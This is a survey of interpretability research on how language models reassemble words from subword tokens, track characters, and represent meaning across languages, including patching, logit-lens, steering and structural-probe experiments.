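To separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter compared po|or, a successful split with a canonicity of 0.91, with err|or, a failed one with 0.48. Both end in "or", so any difference between them at that position must come from the preceding piece, and only attention can bring it there. They patched the output of one attention block at "or" from the successful run into the failed run, then measured how far the final state moved towards the state for "poor".

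Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap on average across 6,409 such pairs, more than at any other layer. The average similarity to the other word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs.

When two words share a first piece, as in fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51), attention brings nearly the same information to the last position in both runs, and patching its output closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the layer-1 MLP block closed 53%. These results suggest that attention carries information about the first piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

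Several checks support this. An attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. With the original patch, the model's top next token matched that of the other word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. A similar patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

Three of the layer's 32 attention heads account for most of the attention effect. Patching all three at once closed 39% of the gap. Their output at the last piece is only slightly aligned with the embedding of the whole word (average cosine similarity 0.053), so attention does not give the MLP a finished representation of the word.

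### Whether the MLP looks words up

Kaplan and colleagues also describe two stages, but in their account the MLP blocks store and retrieve words. To test this, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and used the logit lens to find MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. When they removed these outputs, in about 5% of layers, the share of words the lens could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

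Part of this drop is built into the test, because deleting vectors that point towards a word makes the remaining state point towards it less. A test with capital cities avoids this problem. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing the outputs that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

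Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the model looks words up in a table. They multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. They argue that a lookup would instead show a threshold, because the model either finds an entry or doesn't.

The gradual change does not rule out that the MLP retrieved a stored vector, because the scaling is applied after the MLP produces its output. Halving a retrieved vector would also change the hidden state gradually. A better test would be to vary the signal from attention before it enters the MLP and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps from one word to another.

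The two accounts are also closer than they seem, because Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, which combines several vectors into a word and can store the same word in more than one layer. The accounts still differ on depth. Busigin and Pinter found that deleting the MLP output of any single layer after layer 3 hardly reduced average canonicity, whereas Kaplan and colleagues place retrieval from about layer 3 or 4 onwards. Both could be right if different words depend on different layers. Removing one layer would then harm only a few words and barely change the average. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, chose the layers to remove separately for each word.

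### Longer words and other models

The splits ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion differ only in the first piece, which is three positions before the last. Attention can bring information about the first piece to "tion" directly or through "ic" and "ipa". To test whether "ic" and "ipa" matter, Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states of these two pieces in a successful run with those from the failed run. The two tokens are identical in both runs, so any damage must come from information their hidden states contain about the first piece.

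Replacing all the intermediate states at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, slightly later than the position before it, as expected if information moves along the word step by step. Longer words needed only a few more layers. The hidden state at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 in two-token words and by layer 6 in six-token words.

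The researchers found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers involved varied a lot with the models' positional encoding, the method used to represent token order. RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so their match directly reflects the distance between them. ALiBi lowers attention scores as distance grows. Older models instead learn a vector for each absolute position and add it to the token's embedding. The table lists the first layer at which the last piece closed 80% of the gap.

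| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi (BLOOM) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 5 to 10 | 8 to 14 | 11 to 17 |

A likely explanation is that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which token that is. Busigin and Pinter have not tested this. The best comparison in their data is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which have the same tokeniser and training corpus but different positional encodings. GPT-J, which uses RoPE, took until layer 1 to rebuild two-token words and GPT-Neo took until layer 5, but GPT-J is also several times larger. BLOOM's results are harder to interpret because it is the only model with ALiBi and the only one built for many languages.

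### Predicting failure early

If rebuilding happens in the first few layers, it should be possible to see there whether it has worked. Busigin and Pinter averaged the early hidden states of the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity ($\mu_s$) and of the fifth with the lowest ($\mu_f$), and took the direction between them:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_s - \mu_f}{\lVert \mu_s - \mu_f\rVert}$$

The score of a new split is how far its hidden state extends in this direction. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure; guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2 7B at layer 2, the AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words had an AUROC of 0.91 on other words in sentences.

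The researchers left out the middle 60% of splits, which makes the prediction easier than it would be in practice. A developer could still use it to compare how well a model handles different splits, without waiting for wrong answers.

### Other languages and scripts

The main limitation of *Inside the LLM Word Factory* is that it uses only English words with a single-token form. The model would normally never have to rebuild these words. In a language that the tokeniser splits heavily, most words have no such form, so canonicity cannot measure whether the model rebuilds them.

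In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used the repetition method to study 14 languages, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. One was Odia, an Indian language that needs about ten times as many tokens as English in this model. They tested parts of words as well as whole words and found that the model often builds a word in steps. For example, the name "Layla" consists of the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". After the first layer, the state at "ay" was enough for the model to write "Lay", and after the fifth, the state at "la" was enough for it to write "Layla". They saw the same pattern in languages from English to Gujarati.

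This suggests that detokenisation is not specific to English or to Latin script. But a model can repeat "Lay" by combining two pieces at one position, without representing "Lay" as a meaningful unit. Mehta and colleagues did not patch attention and MLP outputs separately, so their respective roles in Llama 2 remain untested for these languages.

The repetition method can fail for reasons unrelated to words. The researchers generally recovered more useful vocabulary from larger Qwen3.5 models, but the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. It produced reasoning text or extra instructions instead of just repeating the word for nearly half of the 40 Gujarati words they examined.

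More evidence comes from turning rebuilt words into new tokens. Kaplan and colleagues took hidden states for Arabic words in Llama 2 7B, converted them into new embeddings and briefly adjusted these while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For the added words, the model predicted the new token correctly 40.2% of the time, almost as often as the original model had predicted the first piece of the word (41.3%). When they started from the average of the pieces' embeddings instead, the figure was 11.7%. The rebuilt state therefore contains much that the separate pieces do not.

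Mehta and colleagues found the same advantage for most languages in non-Latin scripts, with gains of around 20 percentage points in several of them. For languages in Latin script, the simple average worked best. Hidden states made poor embeddings for languages the model does not officially support, such as Amharic and Southern Sotho. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of these languages are weaker, which would mean that rebuilding depends on training with enough text in a language.

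### Tolerance of unusual splits

A tokeniser always divides the same text in the same way, so a model doesn't normally encounter "cat" as "c" and "at". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks using such unfamiliar splits. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
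|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. On one set of easy science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. This counts as keeping 43% of its performance, although guessing among four answers would give about 25% accuracy. Qwen's scores fell by only a few points on most tests.

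Unlike instruction-tuned models, models that have only been pretrained produce misspelled text such as "I aam glade tio hear" when given a question split into single characters. They still recognise the words, since Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated oddly split words 90.8% of the time before instruction tuning and 92.0% after it. Both versions scored close to chance, at 48.2% and 55.8%, when distinguishing an oddly split but correctly spelled word from a real misspelling.

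Zheng and colleagues infer that models treat odd splits as typos. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the same style, so it produces more typos, while instruction tuning teaches it to answer fluently whatever the question looks like. In support, they found that a small Llama model became tolerant of odd splits only if its tuning data marked the question and the answer as separate turns. Common English words made up 79% of its output with these markers and 7% without them.

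An unusual split can even improve performance. When Llama 3.1 8B received the text as single characters, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at describing what computer code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as in 1|000|000, instead of the tokeniser's 100|000|0, raised accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### The letters inside tokens

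The number that stands for a token contains no information about its letters, so a model has to learn spelling indirectly. Zheng and colleagues mention one explanation for why it would, which is that spelling would help it relate words that have no token in common. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries".

How well models use this information depends on the task and the language. *EXECUTE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, tests whether models can spell words and edit their characters. The table shows Llama 3.3's percentage accuracy in English and three languages with little training data: Amharic, Tamazight (a Berber language) and Santali (spoken mainly in India).

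| Task | English | Amharic | Tamazight | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 99.5 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Insert a character | 13.5 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Swap characters | 12.7 | 93.7 | 97.6 | 92.8 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 75.2 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

In English, the model can spell almost any word but usually fails when asked to change its letters. It is far better at changing letters in the other languages, probably because the tokeniser has few longer pieces for their scripts and so leaves the characters separate. This heavy splitting means these languages take more computation to process, but it helps with this task.

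*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) trained probes to identify a token's characters from hidden states in four models. The probes did moderately well in early layers, worse in middle layers and almost perfectly in late layers. The drop in the middle is consistent with the erasure that Feucht and colleagues observed, and the recovery suggests that models reconstruct the letters when the output requires them. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes stored information about words, which does not depend on the prompt, from a late signal that depends on the question and grows with model size.

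### Counting characters

Models also track the length of tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The input doesn't specify how long a token or a line is. In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, " aluminum.", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model has to start a new line.

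Each token's embedding contains the token's length. Attention heads in the first layer use these lengths to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. The estimate is roughly four times the number of tokens, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 97%.

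The model represents the character count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions of the hidden state. On a straight line, 150 counts would either lie too close together to tell apart or require very long vectors. The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count against the curve for the width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. Several such heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they indicate how many characters remain.

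To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers replaced the average state for the current count with the average for another count $c$:

$$h' = h - \mu_{\text{current}} + \mu_c$$

Changing only the six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line. Deleting them had a large effect on its predictions only where the next token was a line break. The count can therefore be decoded, and the model uses it, even though no token contains it.

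Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "perception" describes the early layers better than "detokenising", since these layers measure the text as well as rebuild its words. They also produced a kind of optical illusion by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose. Some of the counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer broke the line in the right place. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place from which it can make sense to start counting. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and nearly all of the few that seriously disrupted the line break were also common in code.

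## Whether languages share a meaning space, and whether it is English

Once a model has rebuilt a word from its tokens, it could represent English "flower", French "fleur" and Chinese 花 in much the same way, or keep a separate representation for each language. A shared representation could be neutral between languages or closer to English, which makes up most of the training text of many models.

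Researchers have proposed three main answers. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their key decisions in a representation space close to English, whatever language they read and write. In the simplest form of this English-pivot view, a model translates its input into English, processes it and translates the result back.

Wendler and colleagues instead describe a concept space that belongs to no language but is closer to English than to other languages. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to code, images and sound in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that inputs with the same meaning have similar representations in the middle layers, and that people can partly read these representations through the words of the model's dominant training language. The name comes from a theory that a "hub" in the human brain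 combines information from different senses.

The remaining view is that some models do much of their processing in language-specific parts of the hidden state. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) argues this for larger models, and studies of models with more balanced training data suggest the same.

### English words in the middle layers

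Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 models four words with their translations, for example from French to Chinese, followed by a fifth word to translate, such as "fleur", for which the correct next token was 花. They also asked the models to repeat words and to fill gaps in sentences. English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, so if the models use English as a pivot, it should be easy to see.

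Applying the logit lens to the last position after each of the largest model's 80 layers showed that its hidden states went through three phases when it translated into Chinese.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's distribution | Token energy | Most likely language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

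An even spread over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens output contains almost no information in the first half of the model. After that, "flower" gets a high probability, and 花 gets one only in the last ten layers.

Token energy measures how much of a hidden state $h$ lies in directions that affect the output scores. It compares the angles between $h$ and the tokens' output vectors $u_t$ with the angles between the output vectors themselves:

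$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\mathrm{mean}_{t,t'}\,\cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

The typical cosine between the hidden state and an output vector is only 20% of the typical cosine between two output vectors. So while the lens shows "flower", most of the hidden state holds information that the lens cannot decode. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the state represents a concept, rather than concluding that Llama 2 translates into English. They suggest that English output vectors lie closer to concepts because the model was trained on so much English.

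A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers: one for the concept of a flower, one for the language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and one for everything else. Let the output vector of "flower" be (1, 1, 0) and that of 花 be (0.6, −1, 0), so the English word is more strongly tied to the concept.

| Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 |
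|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (10, 0, 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Late layer: (10, −5, 20) | 5 | 11 |

If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 98% in the middle layer, although the number for language is zero. A later layer then changes only that number, which raises 花 to over 99%. The model never represented the English word, even though the readings look like a translation from English to Chinese. An English word in a logit lens is therefore compatible with both the English-pivot view and the concept-space view.

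The vocabulary also affects what the lens can show. When the model had to repeat a word, Chinese became more likely at about the same time as English, whereas in the other languages English came first. All the Chinese words tested were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens for whole words.

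Wu and colleagues tested whether these findings hold for ordinary text and for models trained on other mixes of languages. When Llama 3 processed Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, the lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens than to English ones, even when the model processed English.

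BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced, had no clear intermediate language. The tokens closest to its hidden states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, though Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM. But when Wu and colleagues compared hidden states directly, using 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did in the middle layers of all four models tested, including BLOOM. A model can therefore represent translations similarly even when the lens shows no English, or no recognisable language at all. This favours the semantic hub hypothesis over the idea that models literally translate their input into English.

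### Content words and function words

Translation prompts with one correct answer are weak evidence of how a model writes a sentence. Schut and colleagues had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared. In one French sentence about a boat, Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The English equivalents of the small words "du" and "le" did not appear first.

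This difference held more widely. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did in Llama and Aya, the two models with the most training languages. The table shows the share of all Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared.

| Model | Official training languages | Mandarin words that appeared in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
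| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Schut and colleagues suggest that models trained on more languages rely less on English. They also consider model size as an explanation, but Aya is half the size of Llama and passes through English less often. Some words, such as "water", which is the same in Dutch and English, cannot count as evidence either way, and they report these separately.

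The results fit the claim that the model selects the content of a sentence in a form close to English and determines the grammar in the language it is writing. They are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that it composes a whole English sentence and then translates it, because it would then need English function words too. But the measurements for content words come from the logit lens, so they are ambiguous in the same way as Wendler and colleagues' results. The English word could be the one the model selected or just the closest label for a shared concept.

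### Steering with English vectors

To get evidence that does not depend on the lens, Schut and colleagues changed the hidden states and observed the output. Their method, called steering, adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state with an adjustable strength $\gamma$:

$$h' = h + \gamma v, \qquad v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate})$$

This vector should make the model write more about love. The researchers used sentences in five languages to build such vectors for 72 target words, and added a separate vector for the language they wanted the model to write in. They counted an attempt as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and was not repetitive or nonsensical.

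Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language and a vector from that language was available. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors from all languages should work equally well.

That conclusion assumes that the vectors are equally good estimates. Models usually process English more reliably, so an English vector could be a more accurate estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The vectors for the same word had fairly high cosine similarity across languages, and part of the remaining difference came from the language of the sentences. The advantage of English is therefore evidence against a space in which all languages have equal status, but not against a shared concept space that models reach more accurately from English text. One could test this by averaging the vectors from several other languages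 and checking whether the average works as well as the English vector.

Wu and colleagues also tried to change the sentiment of Llama 3's output with steering vectors, computed as "Good" minus "Bad" in English and from the equivalent words in Spanish and Chinese. They report that English worked about as well as the language of the text, but the changes were small. In Spanish, the positive Spanish vector raised the average sentiment from 0.143 to 0.175, and the English one raised it to 0.159. In Chinese, the positive Chinese vector lowered it from 0.178 to 0.153, and the English one left it almost unchanged at 0.179. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.02 to 0.04, too large to tell from these figures which language steers better.

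Their experiment with computer code had a much clearer effect. In Python, `range(end)` counts from zero up to a limit, and `range(start, end)` also sets the starting point. The researchers took the output vector of the English word "start", subtracted that of "end", and added the result to Llama 2's hidden state just after the opening bracket. In up to 67% of 159 cases, the model then wrote the starting point explicitly, as in `range(0, end)`. The word "start" does not appear in that code, so the vector must have affected something more general than the choice of that token. This supports the claim that code and English share part of their representation, and that the model uses that shared part.

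### Moving a concept from one language to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model can change a concept without changing the language. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last position from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

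| Layer of the patch | Output of the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Patching in the early layers had no effect on the answer. Patching between layers 12 and 16 changed the output language but not the concept, which means that the last position already contained the language but not yet the concept. Patching in later layers changed both.

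To change only the concept, the researchers moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and replaced that token's hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", although neither prompt was a request to translate "book" into Chinese.

This result still has two possible explanations. The model could translate a language-neutral concept into Chinese, or it could have a separate procedure for each pair of languages, such as German to Chinese. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" from five prompts whose input words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose that each state is the sum of a shared concept $z_C$ and a part $z_{\ell_i}$ for the input language. Then the average over $k$ languages is

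$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept intact and blurs together only the language parts. If the model instead had five versions of the concept, the average would be a mixture that no German-to-Chinese or Dutch-to-Chinese procedure was built to handle, and translation should get worse.

The average state gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a state from a single language did. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. The researchers found the same improvement in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B could also define a word from the word's averaged state about as well as from the word itself.

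These experiments are good evidence against fully separate representations, at least for simple words that name things people can picture. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Averaging also cannot show whether the shared concept is neutral or English. None of the five input languages was English, but if the model had converted all five words into an English-like representation of "book", averaging those representations would have worked just as well.

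### The opposite of "small"

Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace in more detail how its Claude models give the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. Together they activated features for largeness, which the models then turned into a word in the language of the question.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the full account of this research, tests the graph by editing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The edits replaced the request for an antonym with one for a synonym, "small" with "hot", or one language with another. Each edit changed the corresponding part of the answer, which suggests that the model represents the operation, the word and the language separately enough to combine them in new ways. However, some edits needed about four times a feature's usual activity. The features can control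 the answer, but at their normal strength they may be only part of what produces it.

The same work found that larger models share more of their features between languages. The proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary evidence that the features active on English text and on its French translation overlap more as the text gets longer. This could have been an artefact, for instance if some features respond only to the position in the text, so they compared the first and last sentences of matching paragraphs. The last sentences generally shared more features than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs the opposite was true. Additional context therefore increased the overlap only between translations, as one would expect if the overlap reflects meaning. Experiments with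 single words or very short prompts may thus underestimate how much a model shares between languages.

### Changing the amount of English in training

Commercial models differ in size, vocabulary and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of English. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90% to 20% and dividing the rest equally among the other four languages. They trained the tokenisers on equal amounts of all five languages so that a model trained on more English would not also have a more English vocabulary.

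Four of the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. Another four had four layers and about 69 million parameters, and were trained on simple stories translated into all five languages. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on each model and calculated the average language entropy of the features in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

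In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The early and late layers therefore contained more features for single languages, and the middle layers contained more features that respond to several. This pattern appeared at every share of English, and also in Meta's much larger Llama 3.2 1B.

Harrasse and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model without English, on equal amounts of text in the other four languages. Its curve had the same shape, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. This is the clearest evidence that a model can develop shared features without English or any other dominant language. English may still have a special role in a model trained mostly on English.

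Other measurements suggest that it has some. The other languages' features overlapped with those of English by 77% to 84%, and the overlap increased with the share of English in training. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that languages converge on English when the training data contains more of it, which fits a concept space that lies nearer to the dominant language. But the other languages overlapped even more with one another, by about 89%. If they all passed through English, one would expect their overlap with English to be the highest.

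In Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer models, entropy was similar in all layers, with no rise and fall. These models are the same type of network as their deeper models, which makes their description of the shared space as a basic property of the architecture look too strong. They suggest that a model must reach a minimum size before the pattern can emerge. The four-layer models also had fewer parameters and simpler training text, so the number of layers may not be the only reason the pattern is missing.

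Attribution graphs for individual predictions agreed with the averages. Features in the middle layers formed clusters that were active in several languages, while most features in the early and late layers were specific to one language. The graphs for determiners stayed mostly language-specific, much as function words did in Schut and colleagues' study.

Some graphs from the model trained on 90% English had no late cluster of English features, which the researchers take as a sign that the model does not always rely on English for meaning. However, they also found that dominant languages have fewer features active on most of their tokens, perhaps because English is the default output and needs no special signal. If so, a missing English cluster could instead mean that the shared representation is already close enough to English.

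Arabic reached the shared features later than the other languages because even the balanced tokeniser often cut Arabic words into small fragments. The model was still reassembling them up to layer 3, about a third of its depth. When the tokeniser left words whole, layer 0 could already link words with the same meaning in different languages. Two languages compared at the same early layer can therefore look separate just because the model is still reassembling words in one of them.

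### Larger and more balanced models

Lim and colleagues studied two families of models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, each in three sizes. They gave them multiple-choice questions in many languages and used the logit lens to compare the full text of the answers in the language of the question with the same answers in English. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$r_\ell = \log\frac{p_\ell(\text{answers in the language of the question})}{p_\ell(\text{answers in English})}$$

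If $r_\ell$ is below zero, the hidden state is closer to English. It was below zero in the middle layers of the smaller models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In Gemma 2 27B, the language of the question became more likely than English from layer 22 onwards.

Lim and colleagues also projected the hidden states for 50 questions in different languages onto a plane. In Gemma 2 9B, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38, although Yoruba stayed apart. In the 27B model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters by language. The researchers conclude that larger models rely more on separate subspaces for each language.

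They argue that this separation makes it harder for a model to apply what it learned in one language to another. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 3B transferred fewer correct answers to languages with a higher $r$ (correlation −0.5), while the 32B model showed no such relationship. On a second benchmark, the correlation was −0.9 or stronger at all three sizes. These correlations do not show that the separation causes poor transfer, because a shortage of training text could make a language both hard for the model and poorly connected to the others.

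A steering experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took the average difference between hidden states for English questions and for the same questions in another language, and added it to the hidden states while the model answered in that language. Gemma 2 2B became more accurate, and its answers agreed more often with those it gave in English. Subtracting the difference made it less accurate. Larger models benefited less, and Qwen 2.5 32B sometimes became more consistent but less accurate. So at least small models do better when their hidden states move towards English.

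Lim and colleagues found that larger models keep languages further apart, while Anthropic found that larger models share more between languages. Both findings could be true because the two groups measured different things. Anthropic counted features that are active in several languages, while $r$ measures which language's output tokens are closest to the hidden state. In the flower example, shifting only the number for language from 0 to −5 changed the lens's output from "flower" to 花, while the concept stayed the same. A larger model could likewise have both more shared concepts and a stronger signal for the language of the text. Taking both measurements on the same family of models would show whether this happens.

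Balanced training data can have a similar effect on the lens. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, summarise work by Zhong and colleagues on models trained on English and Japanese. The intermediate readings for Japanese text were more often Japanese in the model with more balanced data and more often English in the model dominated by English.

Shani and Basirat avoided the logit lens. They collected hidden states from the multilingual models BLOOM and mGPT for 100 translated sentences in each of nine languages, and fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each language's states at every layer. For each token from one language, they calculated how likely it was to belong to each other language's distribution. A language's dominance score is the average of these probabilities.

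No language stood out as a pivot. Most scores, including English's, were about 0.1 in the middle layers and close to zero in the first and last layers. Hindi scored highest, at up to 0.2, and the researchers could not explain why. They consider a score of 0.1 modest because it would mean that each language dominates only a tenth of the tokens from the others.

The figure may also indicate extensive sharing. If the hidden states contained no information about language, each of the nine languages would score 1/9, or 0.11. The middle layers come close to that, but they still contain some information about language. When the method had to pick a single language for each token, it was right more than half the time.

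The tokens that most strongly resembled another language were mainly punctuation marks and names. Among ordinary nouns in English and French, they were mostly borrowed words, such as French "club", or words with a common origin. Such words look alike in both languages, so internal translation isn't needed to explain why their representations are similar.

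## Grammar learned without grammatical labels

English "house", French "maison" and German "Haus" could share a representation because they mean the same thing. It is less obvious that grammar could be shared, because languages order words differently and mark different distinctions. For example, Chinese verbs do not change with the subject, and Turkish has no grammatical gender. But linguists describe most languages with a common set of categories, such as subject, number, tense and dependency (a link between a word and the word it belongs to). Models are not given these categories during pretraining, so researchers have looked for them inside the models.

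### The structural probe

In a dependency tree, every word but one depends on another word, called its head. In "dogs chase small cats", "dogs" and "cats" depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "cats". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

| | dogs | chase | small | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chase | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| small | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
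| cats | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Chase" and "small" are neighbours in the sentence but two links apart in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the hidden states of ELMo and BERT. A hidden state contains much besides grammar, so their structural probe first multiplies it by a matrix $B$, which can discard the rest. The probe's distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

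$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training uses sentences with trees that people have drawn. It looks for the matrix that brings the probe's distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl|\,d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)\,\bigr|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$.

Suppose $B$ places "chase" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "small" at (0, 1, 1). Each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the other links, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. For "dogs" and "small" it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as in the table. Joining the pairs at distance 1 recovers the tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that this always works, because each set of tree distances belongs to exactly one tree.

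Distances do not show which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, in which the squared length of a word's vector matches its depth in the tree. In the example, the depth is 0 for "chase", 1 for "dogs" and "cats", and 2 for "small".

Structural probing worked for ELMo and BERT but not for simpler baselines. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives examples of trees in which the subject and verb stay close even when several plural nouns separate them in the sentence. These trees still contain errors, such as "the" attached to a verb.

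### Universal Dependencies in multilingual BERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, applied the probe to a version of BERT trained on 104 languages and tested 11 of them. They used trees from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages with a single set of labels. The table shows the average percentage of links that each method placed correctly.

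| Method | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 47.9% |
| Probe on a model with untrained layers | 52.9% |
| Probe trained on the ten other languages | 70.4% |
| Probe trained on the same language | 76.8% |

A probe trained without any syntax trees from the test language did nearly as well as one trained on that language. Chinese was an exception, where the probe trained on other languages scored 51.3% and the one trained on Chinese scored 66.3%. The shared information does not seem to be tied to one word order. Probes trained on languages that put adjectives before nouns, such as German, linked French adjectives to their nouns equally well whether the adjective came before or after the noun.

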